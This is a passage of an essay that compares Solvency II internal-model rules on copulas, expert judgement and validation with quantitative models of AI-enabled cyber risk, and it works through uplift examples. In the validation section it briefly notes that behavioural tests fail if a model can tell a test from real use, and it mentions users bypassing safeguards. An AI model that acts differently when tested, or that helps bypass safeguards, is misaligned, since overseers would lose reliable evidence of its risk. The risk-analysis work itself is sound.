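A correlation is a single number that averages over ordinary and terrible years alike. Two risks may have little to do with each other most of the time and still go wrong together in a crisis. A copula lets the modeller describe this. It is a function C that joins separate distributions F₁ and F₂ into a joint one:

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

In practice, the modeller converts each loss to its percentile, specifies how the percentiles move together, and converts back. A Gaussian copula borrows its pattern from the normal distribution. A t copula adds a shared random factor that occasionally magnifies all the risks at once, and with fewer "degrees of freedom" this happens more strongly. Two models can use the same correlation and still disagree about how often two risks both exceed their 1-in-200 losses in the same year:

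| Dependence assumption | Chance that both exceed their 1-in-200 loss |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| t copula, correlation 0.5, 4 degrees of freedom | About 1 in 720 |
| Always together | 1 in 200 |

Fifty years of records will probably contain no such year under any of these assumptions, so the records give little help in choosing between them. The *Briefest Guide to copulas 1.3* suggests asking modellers why they used a Gaussian copula, whether they tried others, and how they picked the degrees of freedom for a t copula. These are good questions that a supervisor can ask without rebuilding the model.

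The choice affects real capital requirements. EIOPA's *Comparative Study on diversification in internal models* (2024) found that different ways of combining risks produced requirements that varied widely, even for insurers with similar business. EIOPA's *Start of a European-wide comparative study on diversification in internal models* (2020) had listed several causes of such differences besides correlations, including the number of risk factors, the shape of each distribution and the dependence in the tails.

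The final step is usually a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws, say, 100,000 simulated years from the joint distribution, adds up the losses in each and sorts the totals. The 500th largest is the estimate of the SCR. On average 500 of the simulated years exceed the true quantile, give or take about 22, so the random error is small. Simulating a million years would make it smaller still, but would not reduce any error in the assumed exponent, scenario or copula.

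### Article 121 and the warning about unsupported detail

Article 121, which appears in full in EIOPA's *Statistical quality standards*, lets the insurer choose among these techniques. It requires sound methods, realistic and justifiable assumptions, current and credible information, and data updated at least once a year. The methods must be consistent with those the insurer uses to value its liabilities, and the model must rank risks well enough for managers to use it in decisions.

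Article 121 also governs what an insurer may count in its own favour. Two of its conditions would transfer well to AI:

- An insurer may take full account of risk mitigation, such as reinsurance, if the model also reflects the risks that the mitigation brings, such as the reinsurer failing to pay. An AI developer could likewise count its safeguards if it included the chance that users get around them.
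- An insurer may count future actions by its managers if it would reasonably expect to take them and allows for the time they need. A developer could count on withdrawing a dangerous model that it hosts itself, but only after the time it takes to notice the misuse and act.

Guidelines 24 to 28 in EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/019* (2014) deal with the forecast. Under Guideline 24, the insurer needs processes that keep its knowledge of its risks current, so that the set of events behind the forecast is exhaustive. Under Guideline 25, it should choose techniques that produce a forecast "rich" enough to capture all the relevant features of those risks, and consider how reliable the extreme quantiles are. Guideline 26 lists what supervisors should weigh when judging richness, including the state of actuarial science, market practice and the complexity of the risk.

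A forecast's richness depends on how much the insurer knows about its risks and how well its method turns that knowledge into a probability distribution of monetary outcomes. EIOPA notes that even a smooth, continuous curve may be of low richness. In Guideline 27, it therefore warns insurers against "unfounded richness", meaning detail in the forecast that their original knowledge does not support, and says that enriching a forecast must not make its extreme quantiles less reliable. The flood insurer with four observations can draw a smooth curve out to the 1-in-10,000 loss, but its choice of α almost entirely determines the curve beyond the fourth flood.

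Guideline 28 applies to firms that calculate a different risk measure and convert it to the 1-in-200 standard with a formula. They must show that the formula's assumptions hold for extreme losses. For example, a firm might estimate its 1-in-100 loss and scale it up. Under a normal distribution centred on zero, the 1-in-200 loss is 11% larger than the 1-in-100 loss. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 2, it is 41% larger. A firm that used the normal formula for a Pareto risk would hold 22% less capital than it needs.

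### How AI risk models are built

Insurers at least have past claims to start from. For AI, Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty to missing knowledge. Better evidence could in principle reduce this kind of uncertainty, unlike the kind that comes from randomness, as in the weather.

The quickest way to get a probability is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over repeated rounds. On average, they put the probability of catastrophic harm from competition between AI developers or states in 2025–2030 at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards. The interval describes how precisely the survey measured the experts' average opinion. It would narrow with more experts even if they were all wrong in the same direction, so a regulator shouldn't read it as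 the range in which the true risk probably lies.

Most modellers prefer to write a causal scenario, a chain of events from an AI capability to a harm, and estimate each link separately. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as an attempted attack, and branches at each step into success or failure. If every step is necessary, the chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances of each step, conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If an attacker has two independent routes that succeed with chances p and q, the chance that at least one works is p + q − pq.

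A Bayesian network is more general. Each node is an uncertain quantity, arrows show what it depends on, and each node has a probability for every combination of its inputs. New evidence about one node then changes the estimates for the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to set risk thresholds, with AI-assisted phishing as a case study. The networks can include defences as well as attacks. But a yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no inputs needs 1,024 probabilities, and a standard network can't represent feedback, such as defenders responding to attackers who then adapt.

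Dependence between parameters is as much of a problem here as it is for insurers. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and according to Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper, most current models assume independence with little justification. That assumption can make a large difference. Suppose an attack has five steps and the average attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, about 3% of attacks succeed. If instead half of attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance at every step, while the other half have a 10% chance, the average at each step is still 50%, but about 30% of attacks succeed.

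### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI has published the most detailed attempt so far. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each, the expected annual damage is the product of four factors:

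number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. The team took these steps from a standard list of 14 attacker objectives.

The team first estimated each factor's value without AI, using data from police, security companies and the press, and a specialist reviewed each model. It then estimated how the factors would change as AI systems solved harder tasks on two cybersecurity benchmarks. For ransomware attacks on small firms, nine of the 43 specialists invited gave these estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each specialist gave up to 50 estimates, each with a range. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts,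 and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and samples every factor from that expert's distributions. If an expert is pessimistic about both the number of attackers and the damage, those estimates stay together, which preserves some of the correlation that sampling each factor independently would lose.

With the best AI of late 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. No single factor drove the increase. Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but the team also found that part of the apparent fall came from the shape of the estimated ranges. The simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges,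 and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average.

Only the ransomware scenario has estimates from both humans and the AI. The AI's probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these gaps, so the humans' estimate of the total increase was sometimes more than ten times as large as the AI's. The humans' distribution was also so skewed that more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes fell below the mean. The spread widened as the assumed AI ability rose.

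A supervisor applying Guideline 27 would question the eight scenarios that rest on simulated experts. Thousands of AI-generated estimates make the output more detailed, but it is unclear how much knowledge they add. Murray and colleagues themselves call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The method paper aims for statements such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage. Unlike an insurer's forecast, however, the cyber models produce a distribution of what the expected annual damage might be. An expected $1 billion a year could mean $1 billion every year or $100 billion once a century, and only the second would concern someone worried about catastrophes. Such a distribution therefore can't be used to find a 1-in-200 loss. The team acknowledges that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, and that modelling the tail separately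 would be better than hoping experts allow for it in their averages.

The models would also fail Article 121's requirement to cover all material risks. The nine scenarios leave out much of cybercrime, and an attack that has never happened has a baseline of zero, which no multiplier can increase. The models also assume attackers make full use of the AI's abilities, and they leave out new defences. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that a single dominant scenario can represent an AI risk, and suggest that many risks are families of interacting scenarios.

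### A dollar figure for one AI model

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the damage from a single AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Its central estimate is that the model would add $67.9 billion in cybercrime damage each year if it were available through a public interface with ordinary access.

They started from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this among ten types of attack. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, making $80 billion. They then assumed that AI adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra ones succeed:

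16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

This calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers used the same AI and also succeeded 12% of the time, the increase for phishing alone would be $35.2 billion. The paper's general formula allows for this effect, but its headline figure omits it.

For break-ins at large companies, the team had two estimates of the chance of success. One came from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. The other multiplied the chances of seven separate steps:

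0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

The two figures differ about sevenfold. The team used 0.60 and did not resolve the disagreement. That figure is also imprecise because it comes from only ten attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 10 is 26% to 88%, and it does not account for any difference between the test network and a real one.

| Assumption | Added damage per year |
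| --- | --- |
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| Chance of success at large companies is 0.084 (calculated here from the published inputs) | About $52 billion |
| AI defences halve the added damage from the commonest attacks | $43.1 billion |
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
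| Only vetted customers can use the model | $0.32 billion |

The sevenfold disagreement changes the total by less than a quarter, because 73% of the damage comes from common, low-skill attacks. The total depends far more on who can use the model, which is also where the evidence is weakest. Anterola and colleagues had no measurements of how well vetting keeps attackers out, and they describe the access figures as their own uncited assumptions. They compare the results with a reference level of $1 billion a year. With public access, the expected damage exceeds that level across the whole range of baselines, so that conclusion is more reliable than any individual figure. As with SaferAI's models, the result is an expected value, and the team did not run a simulation to obtain a distribution around it.

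The same work shows how quickly such inputs become outdated. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed the simulated attack in none of its 10 attempts. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed it in 6. By July the researchers had rejected one of SaferAI's two benchmarks as too easy, because AI models could solve about 93% of it. Article 121's annual data update would therefore be far too slow for AI.

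Anterola and colleagues declined to give a number for biological weapons. Successful attacks are so rare that there is almost no base rate, and the researchers found no validated test that covers the whole path from idea to harm. An insurer in this position couldn't leave a material risk out of a full internal model. An AI regulator would have to decide whether a developer may leave a risk unquantified and, if so, what restrictions would apply.

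### One estimate, three verdicts

A simple example shows what happens when an uncertain estimate meets a fixed limit. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, and without AI each has a 0.001 chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in a year is:

1 − 0.999²⁰ = 1.98%

An AI model multiplies each attempt's chance of success by an uplift U. The limit allows the model to raise the yearly chance of a success by at most one percentage point. The rise is:

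R(U) = 0.999²⁰ − (1 − 0.001U)²⁰

The developer's experts are unsure about U. They describe U − 1, the proportional increase, with a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normal. Its median is 0.5 and its 95th percentile is 4. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

σ = (ln 4 − ln 0.5) / 1.645 = 1.264

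R increases with U, so the median and 95th percentile of the rise can be calculated directly from those of U. Calculating the average rise requires numerical integration or a simulation that draws many values of U, calculates the rise for each and takes the mean.

| Statistic | Uplift | Yearly chance of a success | Rise in percentage points | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 1.5 | 2.96% | 0.98 | Yes |
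| Average | Averaged over all values | 4.06% | 2.08 | No |
| 95th percentile | 5 | 9.54% | 7.56 | No |

Putting the average uplift into the formula gives a rise that is slightly too high, because the chance of at least one success levels off as U grows. The average of U − 1 is 0.5 × exp(σ²/2) = 1.11, so the average uplift is 2.11, which gives a rise of 2.16 points.

The developer passes because its median estimate is 0.02 points below the limit, although its own distribution implies a 49% chance that the true rise exceeds the limit. The median also doesn't reflect how bad the upper half of the distribution is, so the experts could raise their 95th percentile from 4 to 400 without changing it.

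The average is the natural choice for a limit on the chance of an event. If the experts' distribution is right, the overall chance of a successful attack next year, after accounting for uncertainty about U, is 4.06%. The 95th percentile shows how high the chance could plausibly be, and a regulator might prefer it as a margin against error.

The average depends heavily on the part of the distribution the experts know least about. About a third of it comes from the highest 5% of uplift values. If the experts lowered their 95th percentile from 4 to 2, the average increase would fall from 2.1 to 1.4 points, while the median would stay the same. A developer near the limit would therefore have a strong incentive to dispute the 95th percentile.

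The example also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempted attacks, whereas in both published models it can increase that number. If AI raised it from 20 to 21 a year, the median rise would be 1.12 points, and the developer would then fail on all three statistics.

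## Recording and testing expert judgement

The average in the last example depended heavily on the experts' 95th percentile for the uplift, which the developer has no data to check. Insurers have to choose numbers like this throughout their models. Solvency II regulates who supplies the numbers, how the firm turns opinions into an assumption, and what the firm writes down so that someone else can dispute the result, but it doesn't set the numbers themselves.

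### What the law asks for

Article 2 of Delegated Regulation 2015/35, headed *Expert judgement*, has two paragraphs. The first requires an insurer to base its assumptions on the expertise of people who know and understand the risks of the business. The second requires it to tell the internal users of an assumption what it contains, how reliable it is and what its limits are. Internal users include contractors to whom the insurer has outsourced work.

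An AI developer would rarely find one person who meets the first requirement. Its engineers know what the model can do, while specialists in weapons or computer crime know which parts of an attack most people fail at. A similar rule for AI would have to require both kinds of knowledge.

Guidelines 16 to 20 cover expert judgement in detail. Traditional validation works badly on assumptions that rest on judgement, so EIOPA relies first on governance, communication and documentation. It encourages using judgement where no suitable data exist. The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) asked EIOPA to keep four internal-model guidelines, none of which is among these five. That suggests EIOPA never proposed deleting the five, but a firm applying after January 2027 should check that they are still in force.

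### From a question to an approved number

An insurer begins by rating how much each assumption matters. Under Article 222 of the regulation, a change or error in an internal model is material if it could influence anyone who uses the result, including the supervisor. Guideline 16 requires the firm to consider extreme losses in this rating, because an assumption that has little effect in an ordinary year can still determine the 1-in-200 loss. The firm must also rate similar assumptions together. EIOPA's example is a table of correlations, where no single entry has much effect but all of them together can change the result dramatically. Small errors can also combine into a large one in a chain of attack steps. If a developer sets the probability of each of seven steps 10% too low, the product of the seven is less than half what it should be.

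EIOPA describes a process for expert judgement in which the firm defines the problem, selects and briefs the experts, collects the available information, turns it into an assumption, reports it and validates it. The firm records the name and position of everyone who made an essential contribution, with evidence of their expertise, such as education or professional experience. Such credentials don't show whether a person's past estimates were accurate.

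EIOPA distinguishes between the expert who supplies an assumption, the modeller who processes it and the user who relies on the output. Any two of them can misunderstand each other. For example, an expert asked how much AI helps "an attacker" may picture a novice, while the modeller applies the answer to every attacker, including trained ones who need less help. Guideline 18 therefore requires a formal feedback process between those who provide important judgements and those who use them. The firm could show that it followed this process with a summary of how it used the judgement, signed by both sides. It must also disclose how uncertain the assumption is and how much the final result varies with it.

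Under Guideline 19, the written record must give the experts' reasons, the information they used and why the firm rejected the alternatives. EIOPA expects the record to include the opinion of every expert who made an essential contribution, whether or not the firm used it, and to justify each case in which someone changed, overruled or disregarded a judgement. This may be the most valuable rule for an AI developer, because the record would show if a manager had lowered an inconvenient risk estimate.

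The record must also state a period of validity. An earlier version, EIOPA's *Explanatory Text On the Proposal for Guidelines On Pre-application for Internal Models* (2013), referred instead to a start date and a revision date. An expiry date seems safer for AI, because a developer that misses a revision date can keep using the old number.

The level of approval an assumption needs depends on how material it is, and the most important assumptions go to the board. After approval, under Guideline 20, the firm tracks how its important assumptions compare with experience, has independent experts review them, and watches for circumstances that would show they are false.

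### Biases and structured elicitation

Actuaries have always relied on judgement. Ashcroft, Austin and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Expert judgement*, a paper in the *British Actuarial Journal*, that these judgements can have a very large effect on results and decisions, yet often lack transparency, both in what they are and in how people reached them. They proposed a practical framework for the judgement process.

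Several well-known biases explain why the process matters:

- Anchoring: people stay too close to the first number they see, such as last year's assumption.
- Availability: people overrate events that come easily to mind and underrate those that have never happened.
- Overconfidence: people give ranges that are too narrow, so the truth falls outside a "90% range" far more than 10% of the time.
- Deference: people in a meeting drift towards the most senior or most forceful person.

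The Delphi method is mainly a way to limit deference among experts. They answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers in one or more further rounds. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of individual first answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Many of those studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so they provide little evidence about specialists estimating rare disasters. Experts may also agree after several rounds only because they are tired of disagreeing.

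Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts instead. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for a set of test questions whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. A well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true answers below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. With N questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, the organiser calculates:

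2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The accuracy score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large. The organiser reads this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off.

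Suppose two experts each answer ten questions by giving a range divided into two parts. For expert 1, one true answer falls below the range, four fall in each part and one falls above, which gives an accuracy score of 0.83. Expert 2 gives narrower ranges, and three true answers fall below, two in each part and three above, which gives a score of 0.0018. Even if expert 2's ranges earn twice the score for narrowness, expert 1 receives about 230 times as much weight.

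It is disputed whether performance weighting improves estimates. Robert Clemen checked 14 studies and found no significant advantage over equal weighting. Later, in 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies, setting the weights on some of the test questions and checking them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 on a score that combines accuracy and narrowness. They scored higher because their ranges were much narrower, although equal weights were better calibrated on the questions held back. For a limit on catastrophic harm, narrower ranges are not worth the loss of calibration, because a range that is too narrow leaves out the extreme outcomes the limit is meant to control.

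An AI developer would have plenty of questions for testing experts, because it could ask them to predict the results of its own unpublished trials, such as how many novices complete a laboratory task with the model's help. These predictions are close to the judgements the developer needs, but they don't show whether the same experts are good at estimating what real attackers would achieve.

### How forecasters have done on AI

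The best recent evidence on AI forecasts is about technical progress, and most of the errors were underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

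| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
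| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Both of Todd's forecasts in the table were above average among the forecasters he compared himself with. The largest error was in mathematics, where the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 was that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

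Todd chose which forecasts to score, and none of them concerned harm. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so people can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still judge its effects fairly well. A regulator therefore can't multiply every uplift estimate by the same correction factor. But consulting more experts would not have removed the error, since most of them were wrong in the same direction.

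Estimates of the risk itself vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Participants were paid to debate for months, but the gap hardly narrowed. When the institute later checked the questions that could by then be resolved, it found no relationship between participants' accuracy and their views of the long-term risk, so weighting people by accuracy would not have settled the disagreement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

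A 2025 study by the same institute comes closer to an uplift judgement. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model had already done so when the study came out. Their forecast of the date was badly wrong, but a developer doesn't need that forecast because it can run the test. It should give experts the measured result and ask them only about the risk that follows from it.

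Developers may also want to get these judgements from AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Results from a Metaculus tournament suggest rough parity. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so selecting forecasters can matter more than adding them. However, uplift is a conditional question, because it concerns what attackers would achieve if they had the model, and Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that still need testing.

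### A record for the uplift estimate

The record below continues the running example, which limits the rise in the yearly chance of a successful attack to one percentage point. The people, answers, trials and dates are invented. Five experts each gave a median and a 95th percentile for the uplift, and the modeller fitted each pair with a distribution of the same shape as before.

| Expert | Median uplift | 95th percentile | Average rise in percentage points |
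| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (employee) | 1.1 | 2 | 0.51 |
| B (employee) | 1.25 | 3 | 1.06 |
| C (university) | 1.5 | 5 | 2.08 |
| D (former police specialist) | 2 | 9 | 4.00 |
| E (security consultant) | 3.5 | 17 | 8.12 |

The developer subtracted 1 from each of the five medians to get the proportional increase, then took the geometric mean. It did the same for the 95th percentiles. This gives the median of 1.5 and 95th percentile of 5 used earlier.

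| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Assumption | Uplift U has a median of 1.5 and a 95th percentile of 5; U − 1 is lognormal |
| Question | "Consider everyone who would attempt this attack in the coming year without AI. If they all had our hosted model with its present safeguards, by what factor would the average attempt's chance of success change?" |
| Reason for using judgement | No confirmed successful attack exists, and trials cover only two of the five steps |
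| Materiality | Highest grade. Halving or doubling U − 1 changes the average rise from 2.08 points to 1.06 or 4.00 |
| Experts | A to E, with names, positions, relevant work and financial interests in an annex |
| Information supplied | Results of both trials, safeguard tests and a summary of failed attacks since 1990 |
| Method | Briefing on biases, private answers, one anonymous exchange of reasons, then final answers |
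| Rationale | The model helped novices plan in the trials but did little for practical skill, which most of the experts consider the main obstacle |
| Dissent | E believes the model's help with correcting mistakes matters more than the trials could show |
| Changes | B lowered the 95th percentile from 5 to 3 after reading the safeguard tests. No manager altered an answer |
| Rejected alternatives | Averaging the five probability distributions, because E's answers would dominate the tail. Weighting by test questions, because none existed for this attack |
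| Uncertainty | The rise is 0.98 points at the median, 2.08 on average and 7.56 at the 95th percentile |
| Intended use | This attack and the hosted model only. It excludes people whom AI prompts to try for the first time |
| Validity | 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027, or until the model or its safeguards change |
| Feedback | All five experts read how the modeller used their answers. C pointed out that an early version applied them to novices only, and the modeller corrected it |
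| Approval | The board, on 27 November 2026, after an independent reviewer had repeated the calculation |
| Signs that it is false | Trial participants with the model succeed at more than twice the rate of those without it; a working method of bypassing the safeguards stays public for a week; investigators find that AI was decisive in a real attack |

The last field relies mostly on trials and safeguards because attacks are too rare to test the assumption. In the example, the chance of a year without a successful attack is 97% if the uplift is 1.5 and 90% if it is 5. It would take about ten such years to halve the odds that the uplift is 5 rather than 1.5.

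### Does a record make a guess look rigorous?

A critic could accept all this and still call the result a signed-off guess, because nobody knows the uplift and a table with 17 fields doesn't change that. The board may remember "0.98, below the limit" and forget the rest. Staff who must justify every assumption may also prefer numbers that are easy to defend, such as last year's figure or a competitor's. In a presentation of its *Draft Guidelines on Internal Models*, EIOPA said that firms should not see documentation as a compliance exercise, which suggests it saw a risk that they would.

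The usual reply is that a record opens the guess to challenge, and the invented record shows how. A supervisor who saw only "median uplift 1.5" could do little except agree or disagree. With the five answers, the supervisor can see that the two lowest came from the developer's own staff. Combining only the three outsiders' answers in the same way gives a median rise of 2.09 points, more than twice the limit. The supervisor can also try the method the developer rejected, averaging the five distributions, which increases the median rise from 0.98 to 1.02 points and the mean rise from 2.08 to 3.15. If the limit applied to the median, whether the developer met it would depend on a technical choice that few directors would notice, and the developer would need a better reason for that choice than the one in the record.

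This reply works only if someone independent has the time to read the record and the power to act on it. A record that gave only the group's agreed figure and a page of reasons would still deserve most of the criticism, because a reader could not repeat the calculation with different people or a different method. Without a record, the developer would still have to guess an uplift figure to compare its risk with the limit, and it would do so in private, which is the practice Ashcroft and colleagues wanted actuaries to give up.

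A harder problem is that a developer can choose the answer it wants and still fill in the record properly. It could sound out ten experts informally, appoint the five with the lowest estimates and fully document their judgements. EIOPA's guidelines require the firm to report the opinions of the experts who took part, but that wouldn't cover the five it never appointed. An AI regulator could prevent much of this by approving the panel and the question in advance, and by having the experts send their answers to the regulator before the developer sees them.

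## Independent validation of the model

Even a fairly chosen panel can be wrong, and the people who appointed it and built a model on its answers are badly placed to notice. Solvency II therefore requires regular testing by people who neither build nor run the model. These testers can catch many kinds of mistake, but they can never determine from experience alone whether the model's estimate of the 1-in-200 loss is right.

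### What Article 124 and the guidelines require

Article 124, reproduced in full in EIOPA's *Validation standards*, requires a regular cycle of validation. Validators monitor the model's performance, review whether its design still suits the firm, and test its results against experience. The insurer also needs a statistical process to show the supervisor that the capital requirement is appropriate. This process must compare the forecast with past losses and all material new information. The new information matters for rare risks because, for example, a new survey of flood defences may arrive decades before the next great flood. Validators must also check the data, the stability of the results and their sensitivity to key assumptions.

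Guidelines 32 to 42 turn these duties into a procedure. Under Guideline 32, the insurer writes a validation policy that covers its methods, how often it tests each part of the model, what triggers an extra test, who is responsible for each task and what happens when a test finds a problem. When EIOPA consulted on this guideline, some respondents objected that the law didn't require a written policy. EIOPA kept it, partly because insurers already had to document the validation process.

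The results go into a validation report, which the main participants sign. The report explains why each validation tool suits the part of the model it tests and what outcome the validators expected. If they write down the expectation before the test, they will find it harder to explain away an unexpected result.

Under Guideline 36, the insurer must decide in advance which validation results to escalate to more senior people, and the escalation route must keep validation independent of the model's builders. An insurer might decide that any finding that would change the SCR by more than 5% goes directly to the board's risk committee. Without such a rule, whoever finds a problem has to convince the colleagues who caused it that it is serious.

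Under Guideline 35, the insurer must list the known limits of its validation and the circumstances in which validation is ineffective. A regulator should probably read this list first. The flood insurer from the earlier example would have to write that four floods are too few to distinguish an exponent of 2 from one of 1.5. An AI developer might have to write that its behavioural tests don't work if the model can tell a test from real use.

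The insurer's risk-management function is responsible for validating the model and must show that the validation is independent of the model's development and operation. This independence is narrow, since validators can be the insurer's employees or paid consultants as long as they don't build or run the model. If the insurer buys a model from a vendor, it must itself validate the parts relevant to its risks and allow for bias in the vendor's analysis. A similar rule would stop an AI developer from submitting a testing company's report in place of its own validation.

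### Justifying a model and validating it

In supervisory statement SS17/16, the PRA distinguishes justification from validation, which firms tend to conflate. Justification is part of the model's development and means showing that the methods are adequate and relevant and that the assumptions allow for uncertainty. Validation is a regular, independent process that examines whether the specification is appropriate, whether results correspond to experience and how the model performs over time.

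The PRA doesn't accept validation as a substitute for justification, so model builders must explain their choices themselves. It also warns against validation material that mostly justifies the model again, component by component. Even when thorough, such material may leave senior managers and directors unable to challenge the few assumptions that determine the result. The PRA wants validators to concentrate on those assumptions, and boards to follow each important problem until it is fixed.

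By this standard, the risk reports that AI developers publish are mainly justification, because in them the developer explains why it believes the risk is low. Validation requires someone other than the developer to try to show that the risk is not low.

### Why twenty good years prove little

Back-testing compares a forecast with what later happened. The most direct back-test of an SCR counts the years in which the insurer lost more than the SCR. If the true chance of such a breach is p each year, and years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

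| True yearly chance of a breach | Chance of 20 years without one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 200 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% |
| 1 in 50 | 67% |
| 1 in 20 | 36% |

A model that allows a breach in one year out of 50, instead of the intended one in 200, would still have a two-in-three chance of going 20 years without a breach. If a supervisor starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely, 20 years without a breach should raise the supervisor's estimate of the chance that the lower rate is correct from 50% to only 58%.

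To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 200, an insurer needs enough clean years that a rate of 1 in 200 would produce such a run at most 5% of the time:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) = 597.6

That would require 598 independent years without a breach, but Solvency II has run for about ten. For an AI model with a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, the same calculation gives a requirement of about 300,000 years.

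A breach carries more information than a clean year, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Exactly one breach in 20 years is three times as likely if the true rate is 1 in 50 a year as it is if the rate is 1 in 200. A supervisor that rejected every model with a breach in its first 20 years would reject about 10% of the correct models and only a third of those with a true rate of 1 in 50.

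Pooling firms looks like a way out, since 100 insurers produce 2,000 firm-years in two decades. But a market crash or a great storm hits many of them at once. If ρ is the correlation between any two firms' breaches in the same year, n firms give as precise an estimate of the breach rate as this number of independent firms:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between breaches | Independent firms equivalent to 100 | Equivalent firm-years in 20 years |
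| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 336 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 183 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 65 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 brings the total well below 598. The pooled rate also describes the average model and can hide bad ones. If 90 firms have a breach rate of 1 in 450 and the other 10 have 3 in 100, the average is exactly 1 in 200. Pooling would help even less with AI, because there are few frontier developers and a new way around safeguards may work on several companies' models.

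### What validators test instead

Validators can start by testing the model's forecasts of smaller losses. A model that forecasts a 1-in-200 loss also forecasts a 1-in-10 loss, and losses should exceed the 1-in-10 level in about two years out of 20. Five or more such years would be suspicious, because the chance of that is 4% if the model is right and 59% if such years actually occur one year in four. Parts of the model may have far more data, such as daily share prices or thousands of motor claims, and validators can test those parts separately.

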